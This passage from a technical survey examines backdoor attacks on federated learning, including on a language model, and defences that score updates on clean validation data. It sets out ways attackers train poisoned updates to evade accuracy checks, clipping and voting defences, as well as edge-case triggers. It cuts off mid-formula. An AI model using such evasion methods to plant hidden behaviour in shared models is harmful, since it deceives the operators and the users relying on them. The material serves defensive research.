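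Given this result, a rule that permanently banned clients after one failure would have removed more than a quarter of them in 100 rounds. Raising the threshold enough to catch an attacker with near-normal accuracy would be worse, because it would also reject every honest update that scored below the attacker's.

The experiment is less conclusive about how much harm discarding individual updates would do. It reports how many clients failed but not how many updates did. Ten clients a round for 100 rounds submit 1,000 updates, so if each of the 28 clients failed only once, discarding only the failed updates would have removed about 3% of the total. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that excluding all such contributions would have produced a poor global model, but they give no figures. More balanced data or gentler local training would probably bring honest clients' scores closer together and make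 a threshold more useful.

### Training the submission to pass

Splitting requires several clients, but an attacker with one client can include the server's check in its training objective. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the general method constrain-and-scale and write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term is the classification loss on the mixture of clean and backdoor data. The second measures how anomalous the model would look to the server, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The attacker can use any anomaly measure it knows and can optimise. In one test, the anomaly term was based on the angle between the submitted and global models. At a given level of anomaly, this attack reached higher backdoor accuracy than one that only reduced the scaling factor.

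Bhagoji and colleagues applied the same idea against a server with validation data. They trained a small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, with 10,000 images for validation. Ten clients took part in every round, one of them malicious, and all had data from the same distribution. The attacker had a narrower aim than in the experiments above, which was to make the global model classify one particular sandal as a sneaker.

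The plain attack trained only on the sandal with its false label and multiplied the resulting update by ten. After three rounds, the global model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, and it still converged to good validation accuracy. But the attacker's model never came within 10% of the global model's validation accuracy, so a server with a 10% threshold would have rejected every submission.

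They then changed the objective to

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}}(w+\delta) + L_{\text{clean}}(w+\delta) + \rho\,\lVert \delta - \bar\delta_{\text{prev}} \rVert$$

with $\lambda = 10$ and $\rho = 0.0001$. $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on the sandal with the false label, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the attacker's ordinary data, and the last term keeps the update close to the honest clients' average from the previous round. The attacker computes the clean loss at $w + \delta$, the model the server will test. In ordinary model replacement, it would train for clean accuracy first and scale the update afterwards, with no control over how the scaled version performed. Here only the malicious part of the objective gets the extra weight.

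With this objective, the malicious update passed the 10% threshold in 10 of 15 rounds. To improve this, Bhagoji and colleagues separated the two goals. In each pass, the attacker took a step towards misclassifying the sandal, enlarged that step, and then took ten steps to restore clean accuracy and stay near the honest updates. The submitted model's accuracy was then close to the global model's, and the attack avoided detection in almost all rounds.

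The extra training slowed the attack. In round 3, the global model's confidence in the false label was 0.93 under the plain attack and 0.34 under the alternating attack. By round 4, it was 0.99 and 0.88. An attacker who estimated the other clients' updates from the previous round recovered most of the lost speed, and confidence reached 0.89 in round 3.

On a second dataset, used to predict income from US census records, the plain attack also harmed the global model, reducing its accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. The alternating version kept accuracy at 84%, and the model's confidence in the false label was about 0.7.

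These experiments show that a single client can pass a check on raw submissions, but their design helped both the attacker and the server. Because all clients had similar data, the attacker's clean images were a good guide to the server's validation set. Honest clients' scores should also have been close together, so the server could probably have used a threshold much tighter than 10%. When the researchers increased the number of clients to 100, the attacker had less data, which limited how accurate it could make its submission. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also object that the attack targets one image and that the malicious client must take part in every round to maintain the backdoor.

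### Clean accuracy in later experiments

More recent studies have tested stronger attacks, and main-task accuracy is still a poor indicator of them. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six attacks with one malicious client among 100. The server selected ten clients at random each round, so the attacker took part about ten times during a 100-round attack. The table gives the results for the global model with no defence.

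| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batches | 92.21% | 67.03% | 71.25% | 71.31% |
| PGD | 92.05% | 67.32% | 70.74% | 77.65% |
| Neurotoxin | 92.25% | 63.79% | 71.14% | 74.74% |
| Chameleon | 91.73% | 48.78% | 71.91% | 33.09% |
| A3FL | 92.04% | 98.86% | 71.55% | 97.45% |
| SPA | 92.55% | 99.91% | 71.63% | 99.97% |

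PGD keeps the attacker's weights within a fixed distance of an earlier model. Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last longer by placing it in weights that honest clients rarely change. Chameleon is designed to do the same with contrastive learning, which adjusts how similar the model's internal features are for different images. A3FL optimises the trigger pattern. SPA also optimises the trigger and makes the model's internal features for triggered images resemble those of the target class.

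On CIFAR-10, attack success ranges from 49% to almost 100%, while the global model's accuracy varies by less than one percentage point. Accuracy is highest under the most successful attack. A server that tested only accuracy could not tell strong attacks from weak ones.

*FedSurrogate* reports results with and without an attack. With 20 clients and plain averaging, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 89.20% without an attack and 90.25% with four malicious clients, where the attack success rate was 99.77%. Accuracy did not fall, so it gave no sign of the attack. The backdoor itself probably didn't improve accuracy. The difference may be due to malicious clients training for five passes over their data in each round while honest clients trained for two, or it may be ordinary variation between runs.

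An attacker who is active in many rounds can also avoid scaling. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks many attacks and defences under common settings, with 10% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, a scaled attack in one round with a fixed pixel pattern succeeded 99.4% of the time on average, and clipping reduced this to zero. When malicious clients instead sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, success averaged 58.2% near the end of the attack, and clipping reduced it only to 48.9%. Unscaled updates avoid the weak point of model replacement because the server tests the same model that the attacker trained to do well on clean data.

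*BackFed* does not test validation-based scoring. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, because they think having it would conflict with federated learning's privacy guarantees. None of the six defences that Zhu and colleagues compare scores updates by clean accuracy either.

*FedSurrogate* comes closer to a direct test because it includes FLShield, a defence in which trusted participants check updates on held-out data and filter out those that behave differently from the consensus. When every attacker used the full trigger on CIFAR-10, FLShield flagged 12.5% of malicious updates and 9.3% of honest ones, only slightly better than chance. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 99.74%.

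On Fashion-MNIST, FLShield flagged 99% of malicious updates and 1% of honest ones under the same attack, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.30%. Checks on held-out data can therefore catch some backdoors, but FLShield did much worse in other tests. Its detection rate fell to 25.5% when each attacker trained on only a piece of the trigger, and to 6.8% against Neurotoxin. On MNIST, an easier dataset, it caught only 22.8% of updates with the full trigger. These figures come from researchers proposing a competing defence. They are also indirect evidence about simple scorers, because FLShield's rule is more complicated than an accuracy threshold.

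### Attacks that do lower accuracy

Model replacement can disturb the main task if the attacker uses it too early. Substituting the scaled update into the server's formula gives

$$w^{\text{next}} \approx w_{\text{bd}} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{others}}\delta_i$$

The sum of the honest clients' updates is small near convergence. Early in training, these clients are all learning the same basic patterns, so their updates are large and don't cancel. The server then adds updates computed from $w$ to the backdoored model $w_{\text{bd}}$, and the result may be worse than both $w$ and $w_{\text{bd}}$.

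Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, tested single-attempt backdoor attacks on MNIST with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. The model began to converge at about round 20, and the attacker tried once to plant a pixel pattern at around round 10, 15 or 20. Main-task accuracy usually dropped suddenly and then gradually recovered. The drop was larger when clients' data differed more. A server that compared each new global model with the previous one could have noticed the drop and rejected the round.

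Early backdoors can also be less effective. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, where some digits were more common than others overall, the success rate over the ten rounds after injection averaged 15% for an attack in round 11 and 64% for one in round 21. With balanced digits and milder differences between clients, it averaged above 95% in both cases. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the Reddit model in the earliest rounds faded quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 of a 10,000-round run tended to persist. Attackers therefore have a reason to wait, since an early attack can both reduce accuracy and fade sooner.

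Liu and colleagues propose a way to attack early with less disruption. The compromised clients first estimate the mix of classes across all clients and train honestly on data with the same mix, which helps the global model converge. Honest updates then shrink sooner and interfere less with the backdoor. In the setting with the 15% success rate, this preparation raised the rate to 66% when the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients. In most cases it also reduced the drop in accuracy, so a server watching for sudden drops would have had less to detect.

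Accuracy can also dip after convergence. Dao and colleagues trained ALBERT, a small language model, for 2,000 rounds to classify the sentiment of tweets, then attacked it with model replacement. Its clean accuracy was 72.69% before the attack and fell by more than 3% when the attack began. The malicious clients had poisoned all of their training samples, so they had no clean examples to preserve the main task, which may explain the dip. Accuracy returned to normal before the attack ended, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack. A server that relied on the global model's accuracy would have had to respond in the first rounds of the attack.

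## Edge-case backdoors on rare natural inputs

Wang and colleagues use rare natural inputs as triggers, so a person can set off an edge-case backdoor by accident, for example by photographing a Southwest Airlines plane. They don't expect this to happen often, but they worry that the harm would fall mostly on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or members of particular ethnic groups.

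### Defining and estimating rarity

Every input $x$ in a $p$-edge-case set satisfies $P_X(x) \le p$ for some small $p > 0$, where $P_X$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The condition does not restrict labels, so the attacker can assign any label to these inputs. Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$ to keep out easily detected inputs from outside the distribution, although an input with probability zero also satisfies the condition for any $p > 0$. A Southwest plane, for example, is a rare input that an honestly trained model would normally classify correctly as a plane.

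Nobody knows $P_X$ for photographs or handwriting, so an attacker has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues propose doing this with a trained network's penultimate layer, whose outputs the final layer turns into class scores. The attacker feeds ordinary examples through the network, collects the outputs $z$ of that layer and fits a Gaussian mixture to them:

$$\hat p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

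This is a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped clusters, where $K$ is the number of classes. An input is rare if its $z$ falls where the estimated density is low. Using an MNIST classifier, Wang and colleagues found that digits from ARDIS, a collection taken from old Swedish church records, had much lower densities than MNIST's test digits.

The method measures how unusual an input is for one network, which may differ from how often it occurs in the world. Southwest has one of the largest fleets in the United States, so its planes are not rare in photographs of American airports, but CIFAR-10 has no pictures of them, according to Wang and colleagues. For a server that validates on CIFAR-10 images, the share $e$ of triggered inputs is therefore zero, as it is for a pixel pattern. A server that collected its own airport photographs might have many triggered inputs.

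### Five tasks and three attacks

Wang and colleagues hand-picked the rare inputs for their five tasks. The table's image counts for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet include rotated copies.

| Main task | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's label | Rare examples for training / testing | Accuracy at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest planes | "truck" | 784 / 196 | 77.68% |
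| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | ARDIS sevens | "1" | 66 / 1,000 | 88% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class | 268 / 132 | 69.02% |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 200 / 120 | 75% |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | A negative word, such as "rude" | 100 copies, also used for testing | 18.86% |

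The server selected 30 clients per round for EMNIST and ten for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Sentiment140. For Reddit, the main text gives 100 clients per round and the appendix gives ten.

In the simplest attack, called black-box, the attacker controls a client's data but not its training procedure. The client trains as prescribed on a mix of ordinary and rare examples.

An attacker who controls the whole client can use projected gradient descent (PGD). It trains on the same kind of mixture but keeps its weights within a distance $r$ of the current global model $w$. Whenever training carries the weights $w_i$ beyond that distance, the attacker pulls them back along a straight line:

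$$w_i \leftarrow w + r\,\frac{w_i - w}{\lVert w_i - w \rVert}$$

For CIFAR-10, the basic radius was 2, and correcting the weights every ten training steps worked better than correcting them after every step. Against defences that compare clients' updates with one another, the attacker used a smaller radius that shrank from round to round, which hid its update among the honest ones.

The strongest variant combines PGD with model replacement. The attacker trains within a very small radius and then scales up the resulting update. Against a server that clipped CIFAR-10 updates at a length of 2, the radius was 0.1. In a round of ten clients with equal amounts of data, the scaled update would have a length of at most 1, so clipping would not change it.

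PGD should also help an attacker against a server that tests raw submissions on clean data, because an update that stays close to the global model barely changes the clean loss. But such a small update may contain only part of the backdoor, in which case the attacker has to participate repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that attackers who participated less often took longer to plant the backdoor but still succeeded if training continued long enough.

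### Attack success and main-task accuracy

Later replications on CIFAR-10 found different attack strengths. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) tested the attack with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server selected ten clients per round, and all clients had similar data. After 100 rounds of the attack with no defence, the model gave the attacker's label to 89.76% of the rare inputs. Main-task accuracy was 88.14%, compared with 88.71% without an attack. This 0.57-point gap built up over many rounds and is only slightly larger than the 0.45-point standard error calculated earlier for a paired test on 1,000 images.

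Dao and colleagues also used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, but gave the clients unbalanced data. Attack success on CIFAR-10 averaged only 46.6% over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack and never exceeded 50.5%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, it averaged 91.6%. Clipping made no useful difference on either dataset: success was 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and 93.8% on FEMNIST. They conclude that the attack depends on the dataset. The two CIFAR-10 experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results are so far apart.

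Dao and colleagues also say that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed pixel patterns, because natural features carry over better than one memorised pattern. This matches their results on FEMNIST, where the edge-case backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 48 for the pixel pattern. On CIFAR-10 the reverse was true, with zero rounds for the edge-case backdoor and 263 for the pixel pattern, although the edge-case backdoor had barely reached 50% to begin with.

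The backdoor's strength also depends on how much of the attacker's training data is rare. In Wang and colleagues' black-box attack on CIFAR-10, too few rare examples gave a weak backdoor, and so did training on rare examples alone. They state that the attacks work well when more than half of the mixture is rare, but their EMNIST mixture had 66 ARDIS sevens and 100 ordinary digits, or about 40% rare examples. An appendix reports one case where purely rare data worked slightly better than a mixture, but it also moved the model farther from the global one and made the update easier to detect.

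### Honest clients with correctly labelled rare examples

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled rare examples, with an honest share of 0%, 50% or 90%. For Reddit, they wrote positive versions of the Athens sentences and distributed 40,000 or 72,000 copies among the 80,000 clients. The backdoor weakened as the honest share grew, and they believe this is because honest training on these examples erases it.

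Correctly labelled rare examples might be even more useful for validation than for training. In training, they have to outweigh an attacker who keeps restoring the backdoor, and at a 50% share they only partly succeed, whereas validation only requires them to reveal the model's mistakes. A server with a few dozen images of Southwest planes could detect that an update had started to misclassify them as trucks and reject it before averaging. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so the benefit is inferred from their training results.

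### Validation-based defences against edge cases

Wang and colleagues did not test validation scoring at all. They tested five other defences:

- norm clipping, which shortens long updates;
- Krum, which adopts a single client's model;
- Multi-Krum, which averages several models that lie close to their neighbours;
- RFA, which replaces the mean with an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' models;
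- a small amount of random noise added to the global model.

With a carefully chosen radius, the PGD attacks got past all of these defenses. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger, because a server that adopts only the attacker's model carries out model replacement for the attacker. The black-box attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded against clipping and RFA but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, because ordinary training on the poisoned data produced an update with an unusually large norm.

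The paper therefore supports the claim about validation only indirectly. It shows that attackers can plant backdoors on inputs missing from the standard test set while training to preserve accuracy on everything else, but not how a validation-based defence would treat their updates.

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested such a defence, in which clients validate one another's updates on their own clean data. The server first blends each client's update with similar ones or averages groups of similar updates. The validators measure how much each blended model lowers the loss for every class. The server then discards outlying reports, scores each model by its worst class and keeps the best-scoring half.

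On CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, the edge-case attack succeeded 85.71% of the time without a defence. The two versions of FLShield reduced this to 9.18% and 7.65%, compared with 8.67% when the researchers removed every malicious update by hand. These percentages match 168, 18, 15 and 17 of Wang and colleagues' 196 test images, so the last three results differ by at most three images. The defence stopped the backdoor, and the few remaining errors are ones that an honestly trained model also makes.

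This result seems to contradict the argument that clean validation data carry almost no signal. Kabir and colleagues explain it using a different attack, in which malicious clients split a pixel pattern among themselves. The more poisoned images the attackers put in each training batch, the fewer clean ones they had, and the less their updates improved the main task. Updates trained on very few poisoned images could reach the top half, but the backdoor then failed even without a defence. With four poisoned images per batch, it succeeded only 3.31% of the time.

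If the same explanation holds for edge cases, FLShield detected the attackers' weaker performance on ordinary data, which is the $\Delta L_{\text{rest}}$ term in the earlier decomposition, and did not need any images of Southwest planes to do so. An attacker with more clean data or more training time might close that gap. Kabir and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence, but those attackers falsified validation reports rather than trying to improve their main-task performance. FLShield's poor results on CIFAR-10 in *FedSurrogate* are another reason for caution.

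Ranking also discards honest updates. In CIFAR-10 tests against other attacks, the version of FLShield that scores clients one by one caught every malicious update but discarded about 13% of honest ones. In a round without attackers, it would discard half of the honest updates.

A server can also use clean data to help defend against backdoors without computing a validation score. Obioma and colleagues tested FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset and compares the direction of its own update with each client's. The edge-case attack's success rate fell from 89.76% to 9.74%, and main-task accuracy was 86.16%. However, the attackers in this test did not adapt to FLTrust.

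### Adding rare examples to the validation set

A server that knows which inputs the attacker will target needs very few of them to detect the backdoor. Suppose an honest model classifies 78% of Southwest plane images correctly, roughly its accuracy on ordinary images at the start of Wang and colleagues' experiment, and a backdoored model classifies only 10% correctly. The server tests each update on ten of these images and flags it if four or fewer answers are correct. If the images are independent, this rule flags about 1% of honest updates and misses about 0.2% of backdoored ones.

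Valadi and colleagues found a similar number in an easier setting. Their attackers relabelled horses as deer, and FedVal needed 75 validation images, or 7.5 per class, to stop them. Horses are an ordinary CIFAR-10 class, so the server already had examples of the input under attack. They did not test edge cases.

The rare examples need their own score. On the ten planes alone, the backdoor lowers accuracy by 68 points. If the server mixed them into 1,000 ordinary images, the backdoor would lower overall accuracy by about 0.67 points, which is only one and a half times the paired standard error.

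The harder problem is choosing which rare inputs to include in the validation set. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes from Google Images, and a server's operator could have done the same if they had thought to test Southwest planes. But the attacker could have picked another airline, an old type of lorry or an unusual breed of dog. To cover 1,000 such groups with ten images each, the operator would have to label 10,000 images. If the test for each group wrongly flagged honest updates 1% of the time, an honest update would set off ten false alarms on average.

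Stricter thresholds would solve the false-alarm problem with fairly few images per group. If the server tests 20 images per group and flags any update that classifies six or fewer correctly, the false-alarm rate for each group falls below 1 in 100,000, and the server misses only about 0.2% of fully backdoored updates. Across 1,000 groups, fewer than 1% of honest updates would raise an alarm. The number of images needed per group therefore grows slowly with the number of groups, but adding images does not help the server detect a backdoor in a group it does not test.

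These calculations favour the server because they assume that the submitted model contains the whole backdoor and that honest models are equally accurate on rare inputs. A PGD attacker may instead add the backdoor a little at a time. An honest client with few pictures of planes may also return a model that gets most planes wrong, including Southwest ones. To tell such a model from a backdoored one, the server could check whether it still recognises ordinary planes and whether its mistakes on the rare ones all go to the same label.

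The server could use the Gaussian mixture to pick out the photographs with the lowest estimated density from a large unlabelled pool, then pay people to label them. This would cover unusual inputs already in the pool, but an attacker can run the same procedure on its own collection and choose different inputs.

Clients' own data is another possible source of validation examples. *BaFFLe* (2020) has clients check the global model for backdoors using their private examples, which together are more varied than anything the server is likely to collect, and argues that an attacker cannot prepare for validation data this diverse. That argument is weaker for edge cases, because the attacker picks inputs that hardly any client has. If 1% of clients had pictures of Southwest planes and the server asked 20 random clients to validate, the chance of reaching at least one such client would be only 18%.

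### Honest clients with unusual data

A defence that rejects unusual updates can exclude honest clients whose data would teach the model about rare inputs. Wang and colleagues showed this by dividing the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted an update from one of the ten honest clients, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

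In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues spread CIFAR-10 evenly over 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of planes from the Icelandic airline WOW, correctly labelled as planes. An attacker with mislabelled Southwest planes took part for 50 consecutive rounds. They measured fairness as the model's lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by its highest, so 1 means equal accuracy for every client. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected the client with the WOW pictures, and the global model did badly on those planes. Without a defence, the fairness ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

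Krum selects updates by distance, so these experiments don't measure whether validation scoring is fair. Validation scoring can have a similar problem when the validation set has no examples like a client's own. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) examines this case on CIFAR-10 with one attacker and one honest client whose kind of data is missing from the server's set. The paper argues that error-based scores penalise such a client because they depend heavily on the choice of validation data. It also uses counterfactuals, which are inputs altered to change the model's answer, and argues that these are less sensitive to the missing data.

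Correctly labelled rare examples could reduce this unfairness as well as expose backdoors. If the server's set included WOW planes, the client with the WOW pictures would gain credit for improving the model on them, while an attacker who labelled them as trucks would lose credit. Valadi and colleagues found a comparable benefit without an attack when they used US census data to predict income. They added recall for under-represented groups to FedVal's score. This recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds, rose from 19% under plain averaging to 50%.

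Only the groups that the server includes benefit. A client with pictures of some other unusual plane would get no credit for them, and its update might still score below average on everything else. FedVal reduces this problem by giving low-scoring updates less weight instead of removing a fixed number of them, but a malicious update with a middling score then keeps some influence too.

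## Scoring errors class by class

A server can use the same clean validation set but measure errors for each class instead of averaging over the whole set. A backdoor that makes the model classify some cars as birds adds errors to particular classes, so the change may be visible there even when overall accuracy hardly changes. BaFFLe, FLShield and FedVal all use this idea, and each stopped backdoors in its designers' tests.

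### Cars that become birds

Suppose a server has 10,000 validation images, 1,000 from each CIFAR-10 class, and a model that is 90% accurate. At the dataset's usual rate, five of the 1,000 cars are green. An attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model label green cars as birds and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.00% | 89.95% |
| Cars classified wrongly | 50 of 1,000 | 55 of 1,000 |
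| Cars classified as birds | 2 of 1,000 | 7 of 1,000 |

Overall accuracy falls by a twentieth of a point, while the car-to-bird error rate more than triples. The earlier decomposition explains why, because it also holds within a single class $k$:

$$\Delta L_k = e_k\,\Delta L_{\text{trig},k} + (1-e_k)\,\Delta L_{\text{rest},k}$$

Here $e_k$ is the share of that class's images that contain the trigger. Green cars make up 0.05% of all images but 0.5% of cars, so the dilution is ten times weaker. If predictions for cars flip as often as predictions for other classes, the paired test that needed about 495,000 images would need about 4,950 cars, or 49,500 images in a balanced set, which is still most of CIFAR-10.

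The car-to-bird count is more sensitive, because an honest model seldom makes that mistake. If the count averaged two by chance, it would reach seven in about one of every 220 honest models. But the server's operator doesn't know which mistake to look for, and ten classes allow 90 possible confusions. If each count averaged two and varied independently, about a third of honest models would have at least one count of seven or more.

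A backdoor may also affect similar inputs. If the model misclassified 20 ordinary cars as birds along with the green ones, the number of such errors would rise from 2 to 27, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.25 points. This spillover can reveal a backdoor even when the validation set has no triggered images, but it may not happen. If the trigger is a pixel pattern that only the attacker adds, $e_k$ is zero in every class, and the whole table of errors can stay unchanged.

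### A first attempt with server data

Möllering's thesis *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, which preceded BaFFLe, tested whether a server could do this alone. The server held all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. After each round, it computed error rates by true class and by wrongly predicted class. One metric summed the differences between classes within a round, and another summed the changes since the previous round. The server reverted any round whose value was too far from the mean of the previous ten.

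A malicious client took part in every tenth round, scaled its update by ten and tried to plant one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' car backdoors. With the first metric and a limit of three standard deviations, the defence kept the backdoor out in 13 of 18 runs. In the 12 runs where it summed absolute differences, the defence flagged on average 87% of poisoned rounds and 15% of honest ones, but it failed to keep the backdoor out in four of them, including one with green cars.

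A stricter limit gave worse results. With the second metric and a limit of two standard deviations, the server caught 98% of poisoned rounds but also reverted between 82% and 91% of honest ones. Main-task accuracy, normally about 78%, ended at 69% in one version and 47% in the other. Honest changes were probably hard to tell from malicious ones because the training data were unbalanced and the model's accuracy fluctuated a lot from round to round.

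### How BaFFLe reaches a verdict

BaFFLe replaces the single judge with a vote among clients. It tests only the aggregated global model, so it works with secure aggregation. In each round:

1. The server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new global model and a history of recently accepted ones.
2. Each client runs all of these models on its own data. For every class, it measures the share of its images that belong to the class and get a wrong label, and the share that wrongly receive the class's label.
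3. The client calculates how both rates changed between each pair of successive models. With ten classes this gives 20 numbers per round, which it treats as a point in 20-dimensional space.
4. It checks whether the newest point is an outlier, and votes to reject the model if so.
5. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

For the fourth step, BaFFLe uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbours. A value above 1 means the point is more isolated than they are. The client's threshold is the average factor of the most recently accepted updates, so it adapts to how much the model normally changes.

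*BaFFLe* reports tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,550. The clients had unbalanced data, and the server picked ten of them per round. A single malicious client used model replacement to insert a backdoor, which made the model classify cars in front of a striped wall as birds on CIFAR-10 and mislabel an entire class of handwritten characters on FEMNIST.

The main experiment started from a global model that had reached more than 90% accuracy after 10,000 clean rounds. The researchers trained it for 20 more rounds, then switched on the defence and injected poisoned updates at rounds 30, 35 and 40. They ran each configuration five times. With a history of 20 rounds and $q = 5$, BaFFLe detected every poisoned update on both datasets. It wrongly rejected 2.1% to 4.3% of honest rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. The paper reports detection rates instead of attack success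 because a rejected backdoor never enters the accepted model.

A server that ran the same test alone also caught every attack in these configurations, but it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds on CIFAR-10. Much of BaFFLe's advantage therefore comes from voting. If ten validators each raised false alarms independently in 19% of rounds, five or more would do so in the same round only 2.7% of the time. Real validators share some of their mistakes because they test the same model, but the measured rates are close to this figure.

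### Conditions behind the 100% figure

Each configuration included at most 15 poisoned updates. Even a version that caught all 15 could still have a true miss rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Detection also depended heavily on the history length, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. With ten rounds of history, every version missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30 rounds, the clients-only version missed between 20% and 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

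None of the validating clients had images of the backdoor, which made the test harder for the defence and meant that BaFFLe detected only side effects. In the decomposition above, $e_k$ was zero, so all of the signal came from $\Delta L_{\text{rest},k}$. Model replacement may produce such side effects by itself, because it swaps an average of many clients' work for a model that one client trained on its own unbalanced data. The pattern of errors could jump even if that client were honest. The experiments don't separate this effect from the backdoor's.

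FEMNIST was an easier test because any validator with examples of a class can detect that the whole class has been mislabelled. In the experiments, all of the clients detected it. On CIFAR-10 each client held only about 500 images, or about 50 per class if the classes were balanced, so one additional mistake could change a class's error rate by two percentage points. A validator with so little data can detect a large rise in a class's error rate but not the misclassification of a few green cars.

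The adaptive attacker in *BaFFLe* knew the defence and its settings. It trained its model to misclassify only the backdoor images and submitted updates that stayed below the rejection threshold when tested on its own data. Clients and server voting together caught all of these updates under all three ways of dividing the data. Clients voting alone missed 11% under one of them, and the server alone missed a third under two. The rates are all multiples of one-ninth, so each may come from as few as nine updates.

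The paper's argument that an attacker cannot prepare for clients' varied data holds for a single client with 500 images. An attacker that controlled many clients, or collected similar photographs from the web, could better predict how validators would judge its model. The vote also relies on honest validators, and the paper estimates that BaFFLe tolerates at most three malicious clients among the ten.

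BaFFLe also worked without a fully converged model. In another test, training began from scratch and the defence was turned on after roughly 500 rounds, once the model had started to stabilise. It missed only one attack after that, on FEMNIST, and two backdoors planted before it was turned on faded quickly. Earlier in training, honest updates change the error rates sharply, and false alarms could slow convergence, according to the paper.

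When BaFFLe rejects a round, it also discards the honest clients' updates, so frequent attacks waste much of their work. Kabir and colleagues object that attackers could use this to block training. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server selects ten at random, about 10% of rounds include at least one malicious client. That share rises to 65% when 10% of clients are malicious, and to over 99% when 40% are, so a perfect detector would then reject nearly every round.

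Attackers who preserve validation accuracy also give BaFFLe less to measure. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) compares BaFFLe with a new detector using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. BaFFLe's results were unstable across tasks. It did better on two text datasets, news articles and questions from Yahoo Answers, where the backdoor visibly changed the errors on validation data. It did worse on images, where the attackers kept validation accuracy intact. The comparison comes from a competitor, but the pattern is what one would expect, since BaFFLe relies on backdoors changing validation errors as a side effect.

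### FedVal's class-sensitive weights

FedVal weights each update by its score on the server's data. For client $d$ and $K$ classes, Valadi and colleagues define the class-based part of the score as

$$S_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max\!\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L_{\text{avg}}}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_k - L_{k,d})}{\text{MAD}_k} + C s_1\right]$$

$L_{k,d}$ is the loss of the client's model on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ is the average of that loss over all clients, and $\bar L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average over the whole validation set. $\text{MAD}_k$, a mean absolute deviation, measures the spread of the losses. An update therefore gains points in classes where its loss is lower than other clients' losses and loses points where it is higher.

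The factor with the maximum gives extra weight to classes on which the models have high loss. Suppose $s_1$, $s_2$ and $C$ are all 3, their values at the start of the experiments, and one class has twice the average loss. Its factor is then $2^3 = 8$, and an update one deviation worse than average on that class loses 24 points. The constant $C s_1$ gives every client nine points per class, or 90 for ten classes, so a poor result on one class doesn't usually reduce an update's score to zero. The full score adds a similar term for overall loss. In each round the server tries several values of $s_2$ and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss.

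The horse-to-deer test used 40 clients, with ten selected per round. When 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, FedVal kept the share of horses classified as deer close to its level without an attack. Valadi and colleagues also report that FedVal converged when 80% of clients were malicious, but those clients were trying to damage the model in general.

A label swap like this is much easier to detect than a hidden trigger. Horses make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 and have features that distinguish them from deer, so a model that labels every horse a deer loses up to ten points of overall accuracy. A drop that large is still visible when accuracy is averaged over all classes. Fang and colleagues' loss-based rejection rule (LFR), which doesn't score classes separately, protected the model about as well as FedVal did. The experiment is good evidence that clean validation data can stop whole-class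 backdoors, but it doesn't show that class-by-class scoring is necessary.

Class scores made a clearer difference to honest clients with unusual data. In one test without attackers, 70% of clients had no images of two CIFAR-10 classes. Most of the methods compared with FedVal, including plain averaging, ended with almost no accuracy on those classes. LFR kept some accuracy, and FedVal kept more because it gave extra weight to the minority of clients that had those images.

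### Loss impact per class in FLShield

FLShield was tested on less obvious backdoors. Its validators calculate a "loss impact per class". For a candidate model $w'$ and the previous global model $w$, the impact on class $k$ is

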